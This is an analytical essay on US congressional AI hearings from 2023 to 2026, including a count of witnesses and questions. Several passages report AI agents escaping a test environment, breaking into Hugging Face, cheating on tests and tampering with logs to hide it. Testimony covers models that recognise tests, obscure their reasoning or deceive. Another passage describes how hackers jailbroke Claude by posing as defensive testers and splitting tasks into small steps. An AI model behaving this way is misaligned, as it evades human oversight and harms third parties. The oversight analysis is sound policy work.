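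The House passed the budget bill by one vote on 22 May. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to accept it to get certain federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had questioned Altman in 2023 about who would pay musicians, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' voices. She later decided the exceptions were too weak, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

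The opposition was less complete than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed, but in September he said a ban was still on the table and that he was working closely with the White House (Axios, 2025). That month a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled *AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?* (House Judiciary Committee, official transcript, 2026). In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't override state laws by itself, so the administration still needed Congress for that.

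### September 2025: the Action Plan and the parents

In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, the plan for American dominance that Trump had ordered in January. Most of it concerned faster building, less regulation and more exports. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks. The plan was more supportive of safety testing than Cruz's opening statement in May.

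Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified about the administration's AI Action Plan before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 10 September 2025 (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). Cruz introduced his SANDBOX Act the same day.

Six days later, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley what AI chatbots had done to their children. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. A Texas mother who testified anonymously said a chatbot had encouraged her son to harm himself. The other witnesses came from Common Sense Media, which advises families about technology, and the American Psychological Association.

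Hawley and Blumenthal, who had run the 2023 hearings together, responded in October with a bill to ban AI companions for minors. They also continued to address the older worry about catastrophe. On 29 September, less than two weeks after the parents testified, they had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) lists some of these incidents, including loss of control and foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market.

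The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the figure Matheny had suggested in 2023. A company that released one without taking part in the testing would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was tougher than anything Altman or Clark had asked for in 2025, but weaker than the two senators' 2023 outline. It was weaker because a company had to submit its model for testing but did not need a licence to release it. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

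### December 2025: espionage and biology

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and split the work into small steps that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Some of Claude's results were fabricated, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers still had to check them.

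Two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee took up the case on 17 December, at a hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services. The committee had invited Amodei, but Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified instead. The other witnesses were Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon of the security company Quantum Xchange and the security executive Michael Coates. Two years earlier Matheny had warned of AI-made cyber weapons as a future danger, and Graham could now describe an attack that had already happened. It was a case of misuse rather than loss of control, because people had ordered the attack and the model had followed their instructions.

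The same day, another House panel held a hearing on AI's biological risks, which Amodei had stressed in July 2023. Joyce, a doctor, chaired the hearing, titled "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), he praises AI's promise for patients and says the government must keep checking whether its safeguards are adequate. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said those at the hearing had talked a lot about scary uses of AI. "What about the good parts?" he asked, including how AI could help people spot biological risks.

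### January to July 2026: chips, theft and hackers

The House Foreign Affairs Committee began 2026 with a hearing on winning the AI arms race. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that myths were leading policymakers toward "a losing path", according to FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). In March a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Neither title suggests a focus on extinction risk.

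On 16 April the House China committee asked how Chinese companies were obtaining American AI. *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) lists three witnesses from think tanks: Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. The South China Morning Post reported that Alperovitch called computing power the "single most important input to winning". Moolenaar, the chair, quoted the same remark by DeepSeek's founder about the chip embargo that Tim Fist had used a year earlier.

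Ro Khanna, who had replaced Krishnamoorthi as the committee's senior Democrat, asked about distillation, according to the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of a better one, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. Export controls do little to prevent it, because a Chinese company needs access to the American model, not the chips that trained it. Distillation is also a safety problem if the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards.

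Catastrophe came up in the House that month too, at the roundtable where Eli Crane asked whether the country was engineering its own destruction.

AI agents became a regular subject in June. On the 4th, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models, agents and AI coding tools affect cyber security. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google, the security start-up Corridor and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up to work on safety. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, also spoke.

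A week later, senators of both parties warned that the country might lose its technological lead to China. They discussed tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026). The article also mentions stronger safeguards around AI and worries about jobs. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, also found bipartisan support for keeping the lead.

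On 25 June the China committee heard from witnesses, including David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, on economic espionage and subnational influence. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reported testimony that decades of stolen technology had made Beijing stronger, and warnings against broad measures aimed at China. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Saunders had told senators in 2024 how easily OpenAI's employees could have stolen its models, and by 2026 the intelligence committees had taken up the security of AI companies.

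### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber security tasks got out of their test environment, connected to the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, the platform whose chief executive had testified to the House in June 2023. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

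In August House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due on the 24th. Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) reported that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but the Republican majority decided who would be called. In September senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

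Then people in the industry raised the alarm. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Amodei had raised the possibility of a slowdown with senators in 2023, but Clark had not raised it before the China committee in 2025.

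Congressional leaders disagreed about what to do, and not only along party lines:

- Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.
- Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.
- Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. If Trump did not act, he said, Congress must.
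- Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted a ban on superintelligence. Other Democrats preferred safety reviews or compulsory reports of catastrophic risks.

Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was a sponsor of a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. But the House had only four working days left before its members went home to campaign.

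Some of the month's most direct warnings were private. On 16 September, Sanders arranged a closed briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). As with Schumer's forums in 2023, there is no transcript of what the senators asked. A week later, lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

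### 23 September: a hearing on a treaty with China

On the day of Sanders's bill, Khanna held what he called a first-of-its-kind hearing on an AI agreement between the United States and China. It was a shadow hearing, an unofficial event that he convened online with his fellow Democrats. As ranking member of the China committee, he could not schedule an official one. The committee's Republican majority had held an official hearing on import controls a week earlier.

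Democrats on the Select Committee on the CCP announced that the subject would be an agreement to pace the development of AI and deal with shared risks such as loss of control. Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House the next day, and all eleven Democrats on the committee urged him to make AI a central topic. Twenty-six House Democrats had already asked for AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

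Miriam Vogel, chief executive of EqualAI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, testified that good governance does not slow innovation. She wanted companies to manage a system's risks from design to use. Revell (2026) reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* that she cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. Her testimony supported better AI management by companies more clearly than it supported a treaty.

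Khanna had already asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American companies in slowing down until safeguards caught up. After they missed his deadline of 22 September, he followed up with letters. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) describes the five sets of questions he asked: whether they were building systems that could improve themselves, when they expected to reach AGI and whether they could switch such a system off, how they tested models before release, and whether they would let outsiders inspect them. He also asked American intelligence agencies to assess how well Xi and his party understood the risks.

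Beall had wanted talks with China only if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, but Khanna wanted to start at once on a binding treaty with inspections. Nobody yet knew how to verify such a treaty. A government can count missile silos from space, but it is much harder to tell from outside what a data centre is being used to train. Khanna seemed to accept this, since he proposed that American and Chinese scientists form joint working groups to develop verification methods. The groups would be useful even if no treaty followed.

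### 30 September: "Rogue AI"

A week later, Hawley held an official hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", as chair of a subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee. Altman declined to appear. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The day before the hearing, Trump and Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors, and the White House announced that the companies had signed a set of safety commitments. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

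The five witnesses were Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the attack; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems.

Painter told senators that the agents on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had found ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests, then spent days trying to hide it by interfering with logs and disguising how they had done their tasks. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Clark had said in June 2025 that nobody had yet seen models behave in the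 real world as Claude had in the blackmail experiment. The agents' behaviour also began in a test, but they attacked a real company.

### Kokotajlo's forecast

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI forecasting the future of AI until he resigned, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence by automating their own research, and that AI already wrote almost all of their code. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

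He said people are now like managers of AI employees. After automation, they would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, possibly hundreds of times as many as had attacked Hugging Face, and would depend on explanations written by the AIs to understand what was happening inside it. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had admitted that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage with the explanations.

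The Hugging Face agents had known that the attack was outside their task, Kokotajlo said, and did it anyway. They had apparently gone through some training to behave well, and their test scores had looked reasonable. He gave three reasons why such problems would get harder to notice:

- Models increasingly realise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about how they will behave elsewhere.
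- Researchers have been able to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, but this is becoming less informative.
- Models are getting so good at hacking that they might cover up evidence of what they had done.

His short speech did not explain how he had reached the 50 per cent figure, which was a personal estimate, like the 10 per cent that Saunders gave the Senate in 2024. His argument about detection doesn't depend on the date, and the Hugging Face case supported it. The argument also creates a difficulty for the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal were promoting, because a government testing programme could pass a dangerous model if the model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

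The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was much more openness. He said OpenAI had suffered several such incidents, at least one of which seriously compromised its internal systems. It had let METR investigate only one, he said, and spend only six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

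His second recommendation was that the government make companies use less of their computing power for AI research. By recent estimates, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for this. Cutting the share to 10 per cent, for example, would slow the race and leave more for safety research and for customers, who would pay lower prices. The idea avoids the problem with testing, because an inspector would measure how a company uses its chips and would not need to trust the model's behaviour. But the company could relabel its research as product development or safety work, which often involve the same experiments. The rule also would not apply in China.

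Few witnesses had asked Congress as plainly as Kokotajlo did to slow American companies down. Altman proposed licences in 2023 to stop unsafe models, and Beall proposed tests in 2025 to measure the danger. Kokotajlo wanted progress itself to slow, and said a downward bend in the trend would show whether companies meant what they had said about pacing.

### What the other witnesses and senators wanted

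Hobbhahn said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. "These are our warning shots," he told senators. He wanted independent testers inside the companies throughout a model's development, and closer monitoring when the companies used the model themselves. This partly answers the objection about models that recognise tests, since a tester who watches a system at work for months is more likely to see how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. He also wanted companies to keep the chain of thought readable. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not follow. "Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn, explaining that a year earlier researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He said another model could be trained to translate, but he considered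 that solution brittle.

Gaudette returned to human attackers. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems more than it was inventing new ones. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed an attacker towards the network that controlled a water utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed the default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

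Hawley focused mostly on liability. He wanted to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal hacking laws apply when someone uses an agent to commit a crime. He had also preferred lawsuits to agencies in 2023. Ohm thought people could already sue for negligence or defective products, but that Congress should clarify the law. Criminal law was harder to apply, because hacking offences usually require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with humans in mind.

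Ohm went further than Hawley and suggested strict liability when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. That would matter in a case like Hugging Face, where OpenAI could argue that it had tested its agents and they had scored well. Either rule would give companies a reason to be careful before an accident, but neither would be much use after a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

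Most of the Republicans were closer to Trump than to Hawley. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting.

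The Democrats mostly favoured compulsory safety standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments, and worried that companies were not disclosing many incidents. Blumenthal argued for the testing bill. But Gary Peters of Michigan, who had chaired the March 2023 hearing on AI, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because China might not accept the same limits.

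Gallego questioned that assumption. He asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its tightly controlled economy. Toner had made a similar point to Hawley in 2024. The argument suggests that Beijing has its own reasons to fear losing control, and Khanna's proposed treaty would depend on China having such reasons. It does not prove that China would slow down, since a government can censor a chatbot strictly and still want the most powerful model it can get.

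### Hearings after the election

Congress seems to have held no major AI hearings in October or November, when most members were busy with the elections. The subject came back in the first week of December in three quite different forms.

On 1 December a House Science subcommittee under Obernolte discussed how AI was improving American lives. The witnesses included the mathematician Terence Tao and Gevorg Grigoryan, a co-founder of the drug company Generate:Biomedicines, according to the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). The next day the House Oversight Committee held a hearing titled *Defend, Detect, Disclose* on responding to cyber incidents involving AI. At an AI hearing that day, Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked for stronger federal oversight and better cyber security. She also demanded answers about Trump's part in a scandal over the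 chip company Nvidia, according to her *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026).

Khanna held another shadow hearing that week. The witnesses were Ben Angel Chang of the Center for American Continuity, Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had taken part in Schumer's 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios. Khanna recalled the treaty principles he had set out at the Democrats' previous shadow hearing, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). They were global pauses on self-improving AI and on AGI, compulsory kill switches and audits, and a way to verify that Beijing complied.

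In the same speech, Khanna said losing the AI race to China would be a nightmare, and that Congress could tax and regulate AI only if the best models were American. He called his approach "competing with common sense". Pausing AGI is compatible with trying to stay ahead if both countries stop at the same point, but not if one has to stop first. Khanna admitted there would be no comprehensive treaty while Trump was president, and asked for quicker steps, beginning with limits on the use of freely available Chinese models for cyberattacks.

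A House Homeland Security subcommittee has scheduled one more hearing, *Not If, But When*, for 10 December. It will examine whether the country is ready for a major incident, and the witnesses are to include Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute.

Democrats will take over the committees, and the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. They have said they plan to investigate AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is to become speaker, has promised a wide-ranging inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls for the two chambers to set up a joint committee to deal with the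 danger Kokotajlo described, AI that does its own research.

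## How much changed: titles, witnesses and questions compared

The familiar account of the change compares two hearings at which Sam Altman testified, before Senate Judiciary on 16 May 2023 and before Senate Commerce on 8 May 2025, but other committees were discussing AI too. On 16 May 2023 Alex Padilla told the Judiciary subcommittee that he had been going back and forth to another committee's hearing on government use of AI, and he called the day "AI day on The Hill", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The next day a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI and copyright. Akin Gump (2023), a law firm that summarised both Judiciary hearings, lists 17 House members who took part in the copyright hearing, four more than the number of senators who questioned Altman.

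The size of the change therefore depends on the choice of hearings. The table compares five well-known hearings from 2023 with five from 2025. It counts investors as companies and puts advocacy groups with think tanks. It lists former officials and a former chief executive by those former roles, even if they had since taken other posts.

| Date | Committee (chair's party) | Title | Witnesses | Main requests |
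|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary (D) | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | 2 company, 1 university | A licensing agency; IBM preferred rules for particular uses |
| 17 May 2023 | House Judiciary (R) | Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property: Part I | 3 creators or their associations, 1 university, 1 law firm | Protection for artists, and a say for them in any new rules |
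| 22 June 2023 | House Science (R) | Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest | 2 company, 2 university, 1 think tank | Computing power for researchers; reports on the largest training runs |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary (D) | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | 1 company, 2 university | Licences, or compulsory tests before release |
| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary (D) | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | 2 company, 1 university | Licences for the most advanced models; Nvidia wanted few barriers |
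| 2 April 2025 | House Judiciary (R) | Artificial Intelligence: Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition | 3 think tank, 1 former official | One national approach in place of state laws |
| 8 April 2025 | House Science (R) | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | 3 think tank, 1 university | Better enforcement of export controls; preemption |
| 9 April 2025 | House Energy and Commerce (R) | Converting Energy into Intelligence | 2 company, 1 former chief executive, 1 former official | More electricity and faster permits |
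| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce (R) | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | 4 company | Faster building, simpler export rules, light federal regulation |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee (R) | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | 1 company, 2 think tank | Stronger export controls; more government testing |

### Titles and witness lists

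Three of the 2023 titles promise rules, principles or legislation, and none of the 2025 titles does. But all three come from a single series that Blumenthal chaired, so they are better evidence of his interests than of Congress's. No title from either year mentions catastrophe.

Titles can also mislead. The "competition" in the House Judiciary title of April 2025 refers mainly to competition between companies, which antitrust law protects, not to competition with China. The most combative title of the period, "Economic Danger Zone: How America Competes to Win the Future Versus China", dates from February 2023.

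The witness lists changed in a less obvious way, as policy analysts seem to have replaced academics. Each year's five hearings had 19 witnesses in total, and seven of them came from companies both times. University witnesses fell from seven to one, while those from think tanks and advocacy groups rose from one to eight.

Ban and colleagues found that committees call witnesses from both universities and think tanks less often once they have a bill to consider, but in these hearings, committees called one group more often over time and the other less often.

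The categories are crude. Gary Marcus counts as a university witness, although he told senators he had also founded AI companies. The ten hearings are prominent ones, not a random sample, so a different selection would change the totals. Including the Senate Judiciary hearing of September 2025, for example, would add three bereaved or worried parents and no company witnesses.

Counting witnesses by affiliation also misses changes in what they want. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each sent someone in both years, and Altman and Brad Smith testified both times. By 2025, all three companies had stopped asking for a government veto on dangerous models.

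### How many senators raised China, and how many catastrophe

The figures below count the senators who raised each subject in the two Altman hearings. A senator counts once for China if he or she named the country, its government or its companies while questioning witnesses, and once for catastrophe if he or she raised with a witness the idea that AI might cause mass death or escape human control. The figures include second rounds of questioning but exclude opening statements, written questions and anything the witnesses said.

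Counting words would be quicker but less reliable. A search for "china" in the 2023 transcript finds Marcus comparing AI systems to bulls in a china shop and Blumenthal changing the bull to a bomb. Counting "AGI" is also unreliable. In Akin Gump's summary of the copyright hearing, the chair, Darrell Issa, credits "artificial general intelligence" with transforming creative work, but either he or the firm evidently meant generative AI, the kind that produces songs and pictures.

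| | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senators who questioned witnesses | 13 | 22 |
| Named China | 3 | 10 |
| Republicans who named China | 1 of 4 | 7 of 10 |
| Democrats who named China | 2 of 9 | 3 of 12 |
| Raised catastrophe or loss of control | 2 | 0 |

The share of senators who named China roughly doubled, from 23 to 45 per cent. The three in 2023 were Lindsey Graham, Chris Coons and Blumenthal, who mentioned it in passing. Including Hawley, who mentioned China only in his opening statement, would make it four.

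About a quarter of the Democrats named China in 2025, much as in 2023, so nearly all the change was among Republicans, whose share rose from one in four to seven in ten. Four Republicans are too few for a precise estimate of the 2023 rate, but the difference is large. Some of the overall rise comes from having more Republicans at the 2025 hearings. If the senators of 2023 had named China at their parties' 2025 rates, about five of the 13 would have done so.

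The rule misses some talk of rivalry. Brian Schatz spoke of a "near peer competitor" and Andy Kim asked what exactly the race was, and neither named China. It also lumps together senators who wanted opposite things. In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, Ted Budd and Cynthia Lummis use China to argue for quicker permits and fewer state rules. Other senators who named it wanted more restrictions:

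- Jacky Rosen had introduced bills to keep DeepSeek off the devices of government agencies and federal contractors.
- Dan Sullivan objected to American investors financing Chinese AI, and mentioned a $75 million funding round by the venture capital firm Benchmark.
- Maria Cantwell wanted a "tech NATO", in which the five most technologically advanced democracies would tell other countries which suppliers to trust.

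Ten senators named China, but not all of them did so to oppose regulation. John Hickenlooper mentioned Chinese competitors only in passing, while asking how to cool chips.

Questions about catastrophic risk went from very few to none. The two senators who raised it in 2023 were John Kennedy and, on a generous reading, Blumenthal, who quoted Altman before asking about jobs.

If hints also counted, the 2023 total would rise by three senators, to five of 13. Graham recalled the atom bomb and asked whether a drone could choose its own target, Mazie Hirono spoke of "major harms" from AGI, and Hawley asked about a pause.

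Under the same looser rule, four of 22 senators would count in 2025. Tim Sheehy made a Terminator joke, John Fetterman asked about the singularity, Lisa Blunt Rochester wanted to make sure that technology did not take over the human, and Amy Klobuchar used a quotation about heaven and hell. Senators also seem to have had less time each. Blumenthal allowed seven minutes a turn in 2023, while Blunt Rochester complained in 2025 that five minutes would not be enough.

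Akin Gump's summary, a useful check on the 2023 figures, names the same 13 senators. But it reduces Kennedy's three hypotheses to a question about which reforms the witnesses would make, and Blumenthal's quotation to a worry about unemployment. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that no senator raised catastrophe and that only Graham named China while asking questions.

In a summary dated the day of the hearing, the firm put concerns about intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security at the top.

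### Klobuchar in 2023 and 2025

Klobuchar was the only senator who questioned witnesses at both hearings, so comparing her questions helps show how much the setting mattered. In 2023 she began with false information about elections, then moved to local news. She cited a Northwestern University study predicting that by 2025 the United States would have lost a third of the newspapers it had two decades earlier. She and Kennedy had a bill to let news organisations negotiate as a group with companies such as Google and Facebook, and she asked Altman about AI companies using journalists' work without paying. He replied that GPT-4's training had ended in 2021, so it was not a good way to find recent news. She finished by asking Marcus whether researchers should get access to social media companies' data and algorithms.

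Two years later she sounded more hopeful at first. She mentioned the Mayo Clinic, in her state, and the chance of solving rare diseases, and she supported permitting reform and more energy. Then she quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had found it "literally unknowable whether this technology is leading us to heaven or hell". She wanted some rules so that scams and people intent on harm did not set the technology back.

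Most of her questions in 2025, as in 2023, were about deception and about paying people for their work. She asked Altman about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, which the New York Times had just reported were getting worse. He said the problem was getting much better, though OpenAI had not solved it. She asked Smith about the same newspaper bill, and he supported collective negotiation.

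She also raised deepfakes in a second round of questions. One showed the television presenter Al Roker promoting a cure for high blood pressure, and Sony Music had worked with platforms to remove more than 75,000 songs containing unauthorised deepfakes. She wanted the companies to look at a bill that would protect people from having their voice or likeness copied without permission.

In 2025 she no longer asked about elections, probably because no national vote was close, and her introduction now included energy. She did not bring up China or ask about licensing at either hearing.

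Ted Cruz's response to her showed more of the change than her questions did. He answered her line about heaven and hell with an old lawyers' joke that heaven has no law and hell has nothing but law. Then he asked all four witnesses whether America or China was winning. They each had to talk about China because the chairman had asked, but anyone reading only their answers might think they had raised it themselves.

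Marsha Blackburn also appears in both records, although in 2025 she only sent a written question. Her subject was again the rights of artists, but this time she was responding to an argument about China. OpenAI had told the government that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access" to copyrighted data, and had argued that the United States would lose its advantage unless American companies had broad rights to use such material. Blackburn asked Altman whether he was suggesting that the United States treat intellectual property more like China does. He defended existing American law, including fair use, which allows some use of copyrighted work without permission.

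### Comparing committees with themselves

The two Altman hearings differ partly because different committees held them, Senate Judiciary and then Senate Commerce. While Cantwell chaired Commerce, its hearings included "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence" in September 2023 and "The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant" in July 2024. Some of the AI bills the committee approved in 2024 dealt with technical standards, scholarships and small businesses, and several had a Republican co-author. According to Cantwell, the bills died at the end of the year because Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, was not ready to negotiate.

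Judging by those titles and bills, the committee's focus moved under Cruz from transparency, privacy and standards to winning the AI race, and extinction had never been its main subject. Cruz held his first AI hearing in 2016. According to Altman's written statement, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said at that hearing that AGI was between 10 and 100 years away. In 2025 the committee still asked little about AGI.

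The Senate Judiciary Committee changed less than one might expect after Republicans took the majority. When Hawley's subcommittee heard from the parents in September 2025, it focused on harm to the public and who should pay for it, which had also interested Hawley and Blumenthal in 2023.

The House majority did not change between 2023 and 2025, so a change of party control can't explain the differences between its hearings. On the Science Committee, Frank Lucas had already warned about China's research output in June 2023, so "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" added a new example to an existing concern. House Judiciary changed more. In May 2023 its witnesses included a songwriter and a photographer who wanted protection from AI companies, and in April 2025 three of the four came from groups that wanted fewer rules for those companies. Different subcommittees held the two Judiciary hearings, which accounts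 for some of the difference, but Scott Fitzgerald, who chaired the second, and Hank Johnson, who asked there what had changed, took part in both.

When hearings under the same party's majority are compared, witness lists changed the most of the three measures. In the House hearings in the table, think tanks and advocacy groups supplied one of ten witnesses in 2023 and eight of 15 in 2025, while universities went from three of ten to one of 15. Titles changed more in the Senate, but so did the chairs, and House Republicans were already using the language of winning in February 2023. Questioning changed least. Republicans talked much more about China and Democrats about as much as before, while the number of senators asking about catastrophe fell from two to none.

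Members of Congress were still asking about catastrophe in 2025. About four of 14 members asked about it at the China committee's hearing that June, a larger share than the two of 13 senators who raised it with Altman in May 2023. The familiar account overstates the change most when it implies that members stopped asking after 2023.

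## What drove the change

By 8 May 2025, when Altman told Cruz that government approval would be disastrous, Republicans had won the Senate and the White House, DeepSeek had released R1, and AI companies were seeking more electricity. Lobbying had grown, the 2023 licensing plan had failed, and no AI catastrophe had happened. Each of these might explain why the hearings changed. All would have moved the hearings in the same direction, so the easiest way to separate their effects is by date. The new majority cannot explain changes before the November 2024 election, nor can R1 explain changes before 20 January 2025.

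### What had already changed by then

Congress was already discussing China before Altman first testified. Malley (2023) reported that lawmakers introduced nearly 275 measures concerning China in about the first three months of the 118th Congress. Two House committees and a Judiciary subcommittee opened the session with hearings on strategic competition.

Democratic leaders were using similar language by the summer of 2023. In a speech that June, Schumer said that innovation "must be our north star" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

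Opponents of AI regulation had their own hearing in March 2024, when the Republican-led House Oversight Committee took testimony on "White House Overreach on AI". The Senate roadmap put innovation first that May, and in June a House subcommittee drew a connection between AI and the power supply. The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI published its report two weeks after the election, so its members had probably settled on the idea before they knew who had won.

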